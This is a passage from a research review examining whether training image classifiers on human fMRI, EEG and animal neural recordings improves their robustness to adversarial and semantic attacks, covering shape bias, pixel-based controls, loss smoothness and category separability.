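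A 120° hue shift rotates a pixel's red, green and blue values, so a red pixel with values of 200, 40 and 40 becomes green, with values of 40, 200 and 40. The largest change to any of a pixel's three values equals the gap between its highest and lowest values. In a picture with no greys or near-greys, every pixel would change by more than 7/255. If the whole picture were this red, the ℓ2 norm of the change would be about 199, compared with 6.1 for changing the brightness of every pixel by four steps.

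Rotation also easily exceeds the bound. Turning a picture by 10° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels. Where this moves a bright object over a dark background, the pixel values change by most of the brightness scale. A classifier could therefore withstand every perturbation within 7/255 and still misclassify a picture taken with a tilted camera.

Hue shifts and rotations each have only one setting, so an attacker can try every angle in small steps without using gradients. Viewpoints are harder to search because the attacker needs a three-dimensional model of the object or photographs from many sides. Shao and colleagues cite one such search, ViewFool, among the tests of invariance that networks fail and people pass. Generative edits give the attacker the most freedom, and the attacker can pass gradients back through the generator to the numbers that control the picture.

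Semantic attacks are difficult to study because it is hard to decide which changes preserve an object's identity. A change of two brightness steps cannot turn one object into another, but a hue shift can make a lemon look like a lime. A classifier that labels the altered picture "lime" has arguably made no mistake. A fair test needs either people to check the altered pictures or a range of settings narrow enough that the object's identity is not in doubt.

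### Why guidance might help

The theory behind brain guidance concerns natural changes such as a new viewpoint, so it applies more directly to semantic attacks than to pixel noise. Shao and colleagues attribute guided networks' robustness to better-separated categories, so they expect these networks to gain the ventral stream's tolerance of natural changes.

Ordinary training photographs also contain some of the relevant variation, though no adversarial noise. They show dogs from the front, from the side and from above, so the fMRI targets can indicate which views a brain area responds to similarly. If the targets group different views of a dog more closely than a network trained only on labels would, training on them could make the classifier more resistant to new viewpoints.

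Matching brain responses is less promising as a defence against hue changes, because people in the scanner saw photographs with normal colours. The predictors therefore had no examples of how the brain responds to a blue banana. Parts of the visual cortex also respond to colour itself, so a classifier that predicts those responses well has to keep colour information in its features. Training on V1 responses could similarly make a classifier more sensitive to rotation, since V1 cells respond to the orientation of edges. A network might therefore become more resistant to one semantic attack and less resistant to another.

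If fMRI guidance did help, it could also protect against changes that nobody planned for, because unlike adversarial training, it is not tied to a chosen set of perturbations. This has not yet been tested.

### What the studies tested

Shao and colleagues used pixel-based attacks in 2024 and used PGD again in 2026. In the abstract of their 2025 revision, they discuss networks' vulnerability to "minor image perturbations" and the geometry of object categories, but do not mention attacks on hue, pose or viewpoint.

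Shao's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, describes a similar programme. Its abstract covers guidance by successive brain areas, the separation of categories and the use of spatial frequencies, but does not mention semantic attacks either.

The conference abstract *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* examines whether networks that match human visual cortex responses also cope better with pictures unlike those they were trained on. As the title indicates, the more robust networks explained brain responses to such pictures better. This correlation does not show that training a network to match the brain would make it robust. Unusual pictures are also an easier test than a semantic attack, in which someone searches for a version of a picture that the network gets wrong.

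Whether fMRI guidance protects against semantic attacks is therefore an open question.

### Shape against texture

The closest evidence comes from a cue-conflict test, which shows a network an image with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues used such images, including a cat with the texture of an elephant, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They proposed that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture than by overall shape, whereas people rely mainly on shape.

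Style transfer makes the pictures by adjusting an image until a trained network's feature maps resemble those of the photograph that supplies the shape. It also matches the image's texture statistics to those of the photograph that supplies the texture. Each statistic comes from a pair of filters, whose outputs are multiplied at every position and the products added up. If both filters give 1 at positions 1 and 3 and 0 at positions 2 and 4, the sum is 2. If they instead give 1 at positions 2 and 4 and 0 at positions 1 and 3, the sum is still 2. The statistics record which patterns occur together but not where, so they capture texture but little information about shape.

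Shao and colleagues randomly paired photographs from different ImageNet-50 categories and combined each pair in this way. In their example, a llama has the texture of broccoli. If the network answers "llama", it has made a shape-based decision, and if it answers "broccoli", a texture-based one. Any of the other 48 labels counts as incorrect. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

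The unguided network and the other three controls mostly chose texture, so their shape bias was below 50%. The guided networks chose shape more often, especially those guided by later areas, though V2 was again an exception, with a lower shape bias than V1. Networks trained with strong weight decay also chose shape more often, but not as often as those guided by later areas, even though their loss changed about as smoothly around each image.

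The preference for shape therefore follows roughly the same order of brain areas as resistance to PGD. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because adversarial noise can be seen as a subtle disturbance of texture, which should have less effect on a network that relies on shape. But other properties also change from early to late areas, and any of them could produce the same match.

### Wrong answers and the shape score

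The score leaves out incorrect answers. This is common practice: *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) also discards any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. The drawback is that the score can rise when a network does not recognise any more shapes, as in this invented example with 100 pictures:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Incorrect | Shape bias |
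|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Network B recognises no more shapes than A, yet its shape bias is twice as high because it has become worse at recognising textures. Network C has the same shape bias as B but recognises twice as many shapes.

Guessing also pushes the score towards 50%. A network that picks randomly among 50 labels will choose the shape label and the texture label 2% of the time each, giving a shape bias of 50%. A guided network could therefore appear less biased towards texture than the controls only because it had become worse at classifying these pictures. Guessing could not explain a score well above 50%.

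For example, the conference abstract *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* reports a shape bias of 46.6% for an untrained version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with random weights. The network chose the correct shape for only 5.75% of the pictures. Together, these figures imply that about 88% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

The abstract proposes a corrected score:

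corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of all pictures classified by shape)

For the untrained AlexNet, this is √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.164. Across more than 100 trained networks, higher shape bias came at least as much from using texture less as from using shape better. No network classified more than 52.5% of the pictures by shape.

Guided networks may have followed the same pattern. Counting each network's shape, texture and incorrect answers would show whether guidance improved shape recognition or mainly reduced reliance on texture. Relying less on texture might still help against an attack that changes an object's surface, but it would not help a network recognise the object from a new angle.

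### What a preference for shape can mean

A network that ignores texture may still not recognise an object's overall form. It could, for example, identify a llama from the curve of an ear without detecting how the ear, neck and legs fit together. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and Lee (2023) found that networks trained on style-transferred pictures learn to ignore style, but they question whether this shows sensitivity to shape. They propose testing networks with distorted shapes instead.

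The test also forces a choice between texture and shape, which people rarely face. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that people use both local texture and the arrangement of an object's parts, whereas tests of shape bias set the two against each other. A good classifier might use both and switch when one becomes unreliable, an ability that a single percentage does not measure.

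It is also unclear whether the classifiers' preference for shape came from the brain data. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a bias towards texture in the inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition. The recordings came from macaques viewing unfamiliar objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The result may not hold in people or in the brain areas used to train the classifiers. But if human cortex has a similar bias, predicting its responses would not by itself teach a classifier to prefer shape.

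A change in the final layer could explain part of the shift. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that networks trained on ordinary photographs classify mostly by texture, even though their later layers can hold more shape information than their classifications reflect. Guidance might make that information easier for the final layer to use without adding much to it. Training a new final layer to predict shape labels from each guided network's frozen features would show how much shape information the network contains.

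### From shape preference to resistance

The cue-conflict pictures are chosen at random, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time at each of 24 different hues. If its mistakes at different hues were independent, an attacker who tried all 24 would fail on only 8% of photographs (0.9^24). If it always misclassified the same photographs, the attacker would fail on 90%. The classifier's average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would withstand an attack.

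A preference for shape would also help against some semantic attacks more than others. A hue shift leaves the outline in place, so a network that uses outlines can still rely on them. A new viewpoint changes the outline. For example, a mug seen from directly above is a circle with a small bump. A network that depended heavily on outlines could do worse on that image than one that recognised the mug by its glaze.

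Studies of other networks give mixed evidence on whether shape bias improves robustness. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) claim in their title that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. *Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness* (2024) disputes this as a general rule. It also reports that networks trained on cue-conflict pictures, labelled partly by shape and partly by texture, became more resistant to adversarial attack, although the training aimed to balance the two cues rather than favour shape.

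In the poster *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) report that training modelled on the development of human vision made models rely more on shape and made them more robust. Because the same training changed both, it is hard to tell whether the greater reliance on shape caused the gain in robustness.

Testing the existing guided networks directly would take little compute. Trying 72 hues, 5° apart, on all 2,500 validation photographs would require 180,000 classifications per network. A photograph would count as correct only if the network named the object correctly at every hue that people judged to preserve its identity. Gradient masking could not affect the result, because the search uses no gradients. The same procedure would work for rotation, and a set of objects photographed from many angles would allow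 a similar test of viewpoint.

The comparison should include the four controls and a classifier trained on hue-shifted or rotated photographs, which is the obvious simple defence. If the theory about the ventral stream is right, guidance from later areas should help most against changes of viewpoint, for which the brain's tolerance is best established. If the guided networks did no better than the controls, their advantage under PGD would be specific to small pixel changes.

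## Do recordings from animals, or from EEG, give the same result?

Most of the evidence comes from one research group and from fMRI, which blurs together tens of thousands of cells and several seconds of activity. Other groups have trained classifiers on recordings from individual cells in mice and macaques, and on voltages from the human scalp (EEG). Nearly all report some gain in robustness. Several also found that training on a target with little or no information from the brain gives part of the gain, and one group matched the effect of mouse recordings using only the pixels of the photographs.

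### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues showed photographs to awake mice, which could run on a treadmill, and recorded from their primary visual cortex. They used two-photon microscopy, in which a laser shows which cells are active, to record about 8,000 cells at a time. Each experiment used 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 36 pixels and shown for half a second each. The mice saw 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times.

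The recordings were noisy. Li and colleagues calculated how similar the brain's responses to each pair of photographs were, averaging over repeated presentations. Similarities from single presentations had a correlation of only 0.39 with these averages, compared with 0.73 for similarities from the trained predictor. The pattern of similarities was stable across mice. The final target averaged the predictor's similarities over eight recording sessions.

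They then trained five ResNet-18s on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The first had no penalty, and the second used the mouse target. The third used a shuffled version of the mouse similarities, and the fourth used similarities from VGG19, a network already trained on ImageNet. They chose a VGG19 layer that earlier work had found to resemble animal V1. The fifth used the raw recordings without the predictor.

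With the strongest random noise added to the images, the network trained on the mouse target classified about 50% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for the network trained with no penalty. The shuffled targets, the VGG targets and the raw recordings did not help as much. The predictor therefore seems essential, which supports Shao and colleagues' decision to train on predicted responses.

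For the adversarial test, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that would alter the network's label. They used PGD for the ℓ∞ norm. For the ℓ2 norm, they started from an image with a different label and followed the boundary between the labels towards the original. Both searches used the network's gradients. The table gives the median size of the smallest change, so larger numbers mean a more robust network.

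| Training target | Median ℓ∞ change | Gain over no penalty | Median ℓ2 change | Gain over no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | – | 0.09 | – |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 12% | 0.11 | 22% |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 20% | 0.11 | 22% |
| Predicted mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 36% | 0.13 | 44% |

The mouse target gave the best protection under both norms, but the shuffled target gave roughly half as much. The gain under ℓ∞ was 0.0009 with the mouse target and 0.0005 with the shuffled one, and under ℓ2 it was 0.04 and 0.02. The proportions are approximate because the published medians are rounded. The VGG target did no better than the shuffled one, even though it came from real visual features of the correct photographs.

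All these networks were fragile in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0034 is less than one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Li and colleagues compare their result with a median 8.5 times as large, 0.029, for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues.

A later round of tests is harder to interpret because the paper's text and a graph caption don't match. Li and colleagues trained new networks with an improved target and tried more attacks under four norms, including ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes. In the text, they report a gain under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and none under ℓ0, but the caption of the graph for these results lists ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The discrepancy matters because they use the lack of a gain under ℓ0 as evidence against gradient masking.

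They also varied the strength of the penalty. Networks trained with a stronger penalty were more robust to random noise, as one would expect if the penalty caused the improvement. However, each setting had only two or three training runs, and this test did not include adversarial attacks.

Li and colleagues predicted that areas beyond V1 would help more. Later human fMRI results fit that prediction, but mouse V1 recordings cannot test it.

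### Macaque cortex

Macaques are a closer model of human vision, and researchers have recorded from both early and late areas of their ventral stream. The main experiment on V1, *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022), used public recordings from three anaesthetised monkeys. Electrode grids recorded about 100 cells at a time while 956 pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The pictures were either natural images or gratings, which are simple striped patterns.

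Each picture appeared 20 times, and Pirlot and colleagues averaged the repeats. They kept the 80 strongest patterns of activity from each of ten sessions and joined them into a list of 800 numbers. They then used deep canonical correlation to correlate this list with the V1 layer of CORnet-Z while the network learned to classify CIFAR-100.

Accuracy on clean images rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, averaged over five training runs. But a network trained on shuffled recordings came within 0.4 percentage points of that, so the responses to particular pictures accounted for almost none of the gain.

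By contrast, correctly matched recordings protected the network against FGSM attacks more than shuffled ones did. Networks regularised with either kind of recording did better than the unregularised network under weak and moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the matched network was only slightly better than the unregularised one, and the shuffled network was worse.

Pirlot and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random numbers. One set had the same mean and standard deviation as the recordings, and another came from a standard normal distribution. Both improved robustness to weaker attacks, though less than the real recordings did. At the highest attack strengths, the standard normal numbers did best, but no network could recognise the images by then, so this result is little evidence of useful robustness.

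The strongest attack Pirlot and colleagues used was FGSM, which takes only one step. Their comparison between matched and shuffled recordings is therefore informative about the training targets but is weak evidence of a real defence.

In 2021, Safarani and colleagues used a design closer to the two-headed one of Shao and colleagues. According to Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Safarani's team trained VGG19 to classify images and predict responses in macaque V1 at the same time. The network became more robust to 14 kinds of image distortion and more sensitive to the salient parts of objects.

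Researchers have since disagreed about what the study by Safarani and colleagues shows. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, cite it as evidence that neural data can protect against adversarial attacks. But Pirlot and colleagues say that the study did not test adversarial attacks and found no noticeable gain in accuracy. A network that copes with distortions such as noise or altered contrast may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

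Dapello and colleagues used the inferior temporal cortex, a much later area, and linked greater similarity to it with greater robustness. According to Guo and colleagues, the aligned networks resisted white-box attacks better and made errors more like those people make. This agrees with the human finding that guidance from later areas helps, but it does not show that later areas help more than earlier ones, because the macaque studies of V1 used different networks, losses and attacks.

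The three-area method that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2026 could provide that comparison, because setting two of its three penalty weights to zero leaves only one area's penalty. The human ordering would be more convincing if late macaque areas still gave the largest gain when each area was matched to its own block instead of the penultimate layer.

### Human EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but shows only roughly where it comes from. fMRI has the opposite strengths, so agreement between the two would be useful.

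Guo and colleagues used public recordings from ten people who viewed 16,540 photographs, ten for each of 1,654 kinds of object. They kept the signals from 17 electrodes over the back of the head at 100 time points, from 0.2 seconds before each photograph appeared to 0.8 seconds after. The target for one photograph therefore had 1,700 numbers, each averaged over four viewings.

Guo and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it to name the 1,654 kinds of object and to predict one person's EEG from the same photographs. Because every training photograph had its own recording, they did not need a separate neural predictor. They tried 24 designs, which differed in which layers fed the branch that predicted the EEG and in how that branch processed their features. They trained each design on each of ten people's EEG, from three sets of starting weights, for a total of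 720 networks.

They attacked the networks with PGD under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds, and with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image, measured by its ℓ2 norm, that alters the predicted label. They measured the gain as a network's accuracy under attack minus that of a ResNet-50 trained only to classify.

The gains were modest but consistent across starting weights. The networks trained on real EEG gained the most, but those trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers also gained something. Guo and colleagues describe their strongest ℓ2 attacks, with a bound of 1, as severe. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by only about two thirds of a brightness step on the standard 0–255 scale.

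Networks that predicted the EEG more accurately also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 for the three attacks. Guo and colleagues mention a similar result from 2020, based on how well networks predicted the responses of individual cells in macaques.

Differences in network design could also explain this correlation. The networks came in 24 designs, and those that combined features from the third and fourth blocks of the ResNet-50 generally did well on both measures. A good design could improve both EEG prediction and robustness without one causing the other. Guo and colleagues also chose the time window width that gave the highest correlation, and averaged the gain over only the stronger attacks. Both choices could make the relationship look stronger than it would in new data.

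The correlation was strongest for EEG recorded between 90 and 140 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. This is soon after the visual cortex starts to respond, so early signals may be enough to help. fMRI is too slow to show this. But EEG also distinguishes between photographs best at around 100 milliseconds, so the correlation may peak then because the signal is cleanest. The same problem affects the fMRI result for TO, the area with the cleanest recordings.

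The networks predicted signals best at the very back of the head, over early visual cortex, but their accuracy at electrodes slightly further forward correlated more closely with robustness. Signal quality does not easily explain this difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness, which fits the order that Shao and colleagues found. This evidence is indirect, because each network learned from all 17 electrodes at once. Training separate networks on the front and back groups of electrodes would be a better test.

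Guo and colleagues also describe a contemporary study by Lu, Wang and Golomb, who used the same EEG recordings to align several layers of CORnet-S. Lu's team mainly aimed to explain brain and behavioural data better. They tested robustness only with FGSM, so their study adds little to the evidence on defence.

### A second fMRI study

Rakhimberdina, Liu and Murata published *Strengthening robustness under adversarial attacks using brain visual codes* in 2022, two years before the first version of Shao and colleagues' work. Guo and colleagues list the 2022 paper among fMRI-based approaches, and say that research on training with brain data has often used only small image sets such as greyscale CIFAR.

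If the recordings came from human volunteers, as most fMRI recordings do, this is a second human fMRI result, after the one from Shao and colleagues. It would be valuable because it comes from a separate group, so the finding would not depend on one team's software and choices. It would not confirm the ordering of the seven brain areas unless the study also compared guidance from early and late areas under the same conditions.

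### Can pixels replace the brain?

The most serious challenge to the animal results comes from Attias and colleagues, who reproduced the mouse experiment. They compared the predicted mouse similarities used as the training target with similarities calculated directly from pixels. To calculate the pixel similarities, they subtracted the mean from the photographs' brightness values and took the cosine similarity between each pair. The two sets correlated at 0.83, so pixels alone account for about 69% of the variance in the mouse target.

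They first used the pixel similarities as the target without changing them. The network became somewhat more robust to random noise and to one attack, but not to FGSM images transferred from another network. Attias and colleagues noticed that the mouse similarities had much the same pattern as the pixel similarities but with higher contrast, so they exaggerated the pixel version with a simple rule:

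target = 1 if the pixel similarity is above T, −1 if it is below −T, and 0 otherwise

For the main experiments, the threshold T was 0.8. These similarities are invented:

| Pair of photographs | Pixel similarity | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Two shots of the same beach, seconds apart | 0.93 | 1 |
| The beach and a parked car | 0.35 | 0 |
| The beach and a near-negative of it | −0.88 | −1 |

The penalty pushes the network to give almost identical features to photographs with nearly the same pixels, as if each were an adversarial version of the other. It pushes most other pairs towards unrelated features. The penalty uses no brain data or labels.

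Networks trained on the pixel target were about as robust as those trained on the mouse target to random noise, transferred FGSM images and the Boundary Attack, which starts from a badly altered image and shrinks the alteration while keeping the wrong label. The two experiments were closely matched, with the same type of network, the same greyscale CIFAR-10 images and the same ImageNet photographs, though the pixel target had seven training runs and the mouse target had five networks.

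The pixel method also takes less computation. Each training step adds 16 pairs of photographs to a batch of 64 labelled images, or 50% more images, whereas Li and colleagues roughly doubled the number. The penalty still improved robustness when it used only 100 photographs, which give 4,950 pairs. The method worked with colour images and with other image sets, including the CIFAR-10 training photographs themselves.

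If these results hold in general, this kind of penalty does not need mouse recordings. The recordings would only have provided information about which photographs had similar pixels, which can be computed directly from the photographs.

#### What the shuffled controls can answer

In the mouse, macaque and EEG experiments, correctly matched brain data gave more robustness than shuffled data, so part of the benefit seems to depend on pairing each photograph with the right response.

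But shuffling removes both what the brain adds to the image and what the response carries over from the pixels. A target made from pixels would also become less useful after shuffling. The controls therefore show that the target needs to match the image, but not that it has to come from a brain.

Because shuffled targets also add robustness, Pirlot and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both suggest that the statistics of brain signals help even when the signals are paired with the wrong pictures. Neither group knows which statistics matter. According to Pirlot and colleagues, Nassar and colleagues tried one possibility in 2020. Patterns of activity in mouse visual cortex, ranked by strength, follow a rule in which the tenth pattern has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Training a network to follow this rule made it more robust without using any recordings directly, though only on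 handwritten digits.

Shao and colleagues found no such benefit from shuffled targets, and the difference may be due to how each group shuffled. If an image is paired with a different wrong response at every step, the network can learn only the average response, but if the pairing stays fixed throughout training, the network can partly learn it, which will change its features. Researchers who keep reshuffling the responses may therefore attribute to brain data a benefit that any fixed target would bring.

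#### Limits of the pixel result

Attias and colleagues tested only black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not have the network's weights. They did not run PGD, a white-box attack, on the pixel-trained networks. The mouse target's 36% gain was measured with such an attack, so brain data may still protect against strong attacks in a way that pixels do not. Most of their Boundary Attack results used only 50 steps, and a longer search would find smaller perturbations.

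The pixel penalty failed against some attacks, including SimBA, which tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. It was also less useful against some everyday distortions and did best against fine-grained ones. Attias and colleagues do not claim that it matches the best conventional defences.

The 0.83 correlation compares pixels with *predicted* mouse responses, and the predictor is a network with only three layers that receives the pixels as input. Its predictions matched the recorded similarities imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.73. Such a shallow network may keep the part of the brain's response that follows the pixels most directly and lose the rest, so the real mouse cortex could be less pixel-like than the target Li and colleagues took from it.

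#### Does the challenge extend to human fMRI?

Pixel similarity plausibly approximates similarity between responses in V1, the first cortical stage of vision, but it is a poor approximation for later areas, where two photographs of the same object can produce similar responses even if few of their pixels match. If pixel similarity explained the gains, V1 should be at least as useful a training target as any later area. Shao and colleagues found that V1 and V2 gave the smallest gains, so pixel similarity does not obviously explain their main result.

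A network trained on object names could still work as another substitute for brain recordings. A later brain area might help because its responses group photographs by object, and such a network could supply a similar grouping without a scanner. The mouse study did not test this, because Li and colleagues took their VGG target from a fairly early layer, chosen to match V1. The human experiments did not test it either, because they included no predictor trained on object names.

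Researchers could test this directly in both species by calculating how much of the brain target a simple image-based measure predicts, subtracting that part and training a classifier on the remainder. In the mouse data, removing pixel similarity would leave about 31% of the target's variance. If training on the remainder still improved robustness under PGD, the brain data would be contributing something beyond pixel similarity. If the gain disappeared, it would be hard to justify using the recordings as a defence.

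### Null and near-null results

When Pirlot and colleagues applied their penalty to ResNet-50, a much stronger network than CORnet-Z, accuracy on clean images rose only from 68.14% to 68.61% at best, and stronger penalties lowered it. Pirlot and colleagues suggest that a good classifier may already have learned some of what it could learn from the monkey recordings. They did not attack these networks, so it is unknown whether robustness gains shrink in the same way.

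Brain data also failed to help when it was too noisy. The raw mouse recordings helped less than the predicted responses, even though both came from the same cells. A recording's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model that processes it, but this does not necessarily count against brain guidance.

Liu's *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Through Pretraining on Neural Data* instead used neural data to pretrain a classifier. It is an unreviewed student project from a Stanford course and deserves much less weight than the research papers, whatever it found. Any failure could be due to the neural data, the short time available or an undetected error.

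Student reports are still worth noticing because experiments that train a network on brain data and find no change often go unpublished. The published studies may therefore overstate how often the method works.

### Common ground, and why the gains cannot be averaged

In mice, macaques and people, networks trained on correctly matched brain data resisted attack better than networks trained without brain data. Where researchers tried shuffled data, the matched data did better at the attack strengths that matter. Recordings this different are unlikely to share a technical fault, so the effect does not seem peculiar to fMRI. The gains are small compared with those from adversarial training, as Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both acknowledge.

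It would be natural to combine the results into one average gain. The experiments differ too much for that:

| Study | Recordings | Network and guided layer | Images classified | Attack | Measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1, single cells | ResNet-18, usually an early layer | CIFAR-10, greyscale | PGD and a boundary search | Median size of the smallest successful change |
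| Pirlot and colleagues | Macaque V1, single cells | CORnet-Z, V1 layer | CIFAR-100 | FGSM | Accuracy at each attack strength |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG, 17 electrodes | ResNet-50, various layers | 1,654 kinds of object | PGD, Carlini and Wagner | Accuracy minus that of an ordinary network |
| Shao and colleagues | Human fMRI, seven areas | ResNet-18, penultimate layer | 50 ImageNet categories | PGD, AutoAttack and others | Accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, later robust AUC |

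Converting one measure into another requires the full results for every image. In Li and colleagues' tests, the median change PGD needed to fool the network was 0.0025 for the ordinary network and 0.0034 for the mouse-trained one. At a bound of 0.003, the ordinary network would therefore be right on fewer than half the images and the mouse-trained one on more than half. At 4/255, more than four times the larger median, both would probably be wrong on nearly all the images, so the mouse-trained network could show a clear gain at one bound and none at the other.

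The studies are not fully independent either. Attias and colleagues reused the mouse recordings and code of Li and colleagues, so treating the two as separate animal experiments would count the same mice twice.

A fair comparison would train one type of network on one set of photographs and change only the brain recordings it learns to match. Two controls would instead learn to match a fixed shuffled target and a pixel-based one. Every version would face the same white-box attacks at the same perturbation bounds. Public recordings from mice, macaques and people exist, but they are responses to different photographs, so each dataset would first need a predictor to estimate responses to the shared set.

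## Why would matching the brain make a classifier more robust?

Brain-guided training assumes that the cortex represents images in a stable way and that a classifier can acquire this stability. Few studies have checked directly whether cortical responses stay stable under attack, and more have examined how guidance changes the classifier. Shao and colleagues have examined how steeply the classifier's loss rises around each image, how it arranges categories, and how much it relies on coarse or fine detail. Guidance changes all three, generally more when it comes from later brain areas. To find out which of the three makes the classifier robust, researchers have to change one without changing the others.

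### Does the cortex stay stable under attack?

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) showed adversarial images to three people in an fMRI scanner. They made two new pictures from each of 40 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly with more than 99% confidence.

They made the first picture by adding random noise of up to five brightness steps to every pixel and keeping the result if AlexNet's probability for a chosen wrong label had risen. They repeated this until the probability passed 50%. People still recognised the object. The second picture looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the original photograph's label with more than 99% confidence.

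Each participant saw every picture ten times. In all the early visual areas, the similarity between brain responses largely followed what people perceived. The altered photographs produced responses like those to the originals, but the noise pictures did not. Models that predicted brain responses to ordinary photographs also predicted responses to the altered photographs, but failed for the noise pictures. In AlexNet, no layer before the output grouped the noise pictures with the photographs whose labels they shared.

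These results support the premise only in part. The noise targeted AlexNet's weaknesses, so for the brain this was a transfer attack. The 120 pictures also included no photographs with an equal amount of random noise. Early visual cortex may respond little to any noise that weak, or fMRI may be too coarse to detect the change.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gradient-based method of altering images, which pushed AlexNet's confidence in the wrong label above 99%. They did not show these images to people in the scanner because the images looked identical to the originals. The experiment therefore left out the nearly invisible perturbations that brain-guided classifiers have been tested against.

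Guo and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that ran the EEG experiments, challenge the premise in a paper titled *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. Shao and colleagues cite it as a partly successful search for images that mislead biological vision. They also cite work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018) on adversarial examples that fool people who have only a short time to look.

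If Guo and colleagues are right, an ordinary classifier could still benefit from copying the brain's responses, since it is far less robust than an adversarially trained one. But copying them would offer no clear way to exceed the robustness that adversarial training already provides. People might still resist attacks better than any one group of their brain cells does, for example because the brain combines signals from many cells or processes an image more than once. A classifier that learned to match one brain area would not gain those advantages.

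### A smoother loss

An attack works by raising the classifier's loss, so a classifier whose loss changes slowly around each image should be harder to fool. Shao and colleagues measured this with the worst-case gradient norm:

L_smooth = maximum over x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖∇ℓ(x̂, y)‖₂

x is the original image, x̂ is any altered version within the bound, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The norm is the steepest slope of the loss within that bound. The smoothness score is exp(−L_smooth), so a higher score means a smoother loss surface.

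The slope limits the damage an attack can do, because the loss cannot rise by more than the steepest slope times the distance travelled. At a bound of 4/255, an ImageNet picture can move an ℓ2 distance of at most 6.1. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.105:

| Worst-case gradient norm | Smoothness score | Largest possible rise in loss | Lowest possible probability of the correct label |
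|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 3.04 | 0.04 |

In the first case no attack within the bound can change the label. In the second, the slope alone gives no such assurance.

The measured scores are not a guarantee either, because Shao and colleagues calculated the slope at only one adversarial version of each image, found with PGD, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere. They also plotted the loss surface around a photograph of broccoli, along the two directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The surface was smoother for the V4-guided network than for the unguided one, and smoother again for the TO-guided network. Across all the networks, smoothness followed the same order of brain areas as robustness, except that the V2-guided network was slightly less smooth than the V1-guided one.

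The five weight-decay networks resisted transferred adversarial images less well than guided networks of similar smoothness. Resistance also varied less with smoothness among the guided networks. Both results suggest that something besides smoothness contributed to the guided networks' resistance.

Shao and colleagues reported this matched comparison only for transfer attacks, which give an advantage to networks whose features differ from those of the network used to make the adversarial images. A more direct test would compare guided and weight-decay networks of equal smoothness under white-box PGD. If they were equally robust, smoothness could still explain the protection against attacks aimed directly at a network.

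The smoothness score also depends on how confident a network is, because scaling down the final layer usually lowers the worst-case slope without changing any predicted label. Weight decay shrinks the final layer along with the rest of the network, so a network trained with it could match a guided network's smoothness partly by being less confident. Two networks with the same score may therefore differ in how hard they are to fool.

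Even without these problems, smoothness would only partly explain the robustness. A network whose loss rises slowly near an image is robust there almost by definition. This doesn't explain why training on brain responses to clean photographs should flatten the loss.

### Compact, well-separated categories

The reason might be the way a network arranges its categories. Every photograph corresponds to a point in the space of a network's features or a brain area's responses. The points for all possible pictures of a category, such as dogs or buses, form that category's manifold. In 2007, DiCarlo and Cox proposed that these manifolds start out tangled together and that the ventral stream gradually separates them.

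Two categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, for example with all the dogs on one side and all the buses on the other. A classifier's final layer can draw only flat boundaries, so it depends on earlier layers to make the categories separable. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes how to measure separability for many categories at once, by assigning them at random to two groups and finding the largest number of categories for which a flat boundary can usually separate the groups. Researchers call measures of this kind manifold capacity.

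Two properties determine a manifold's extent:

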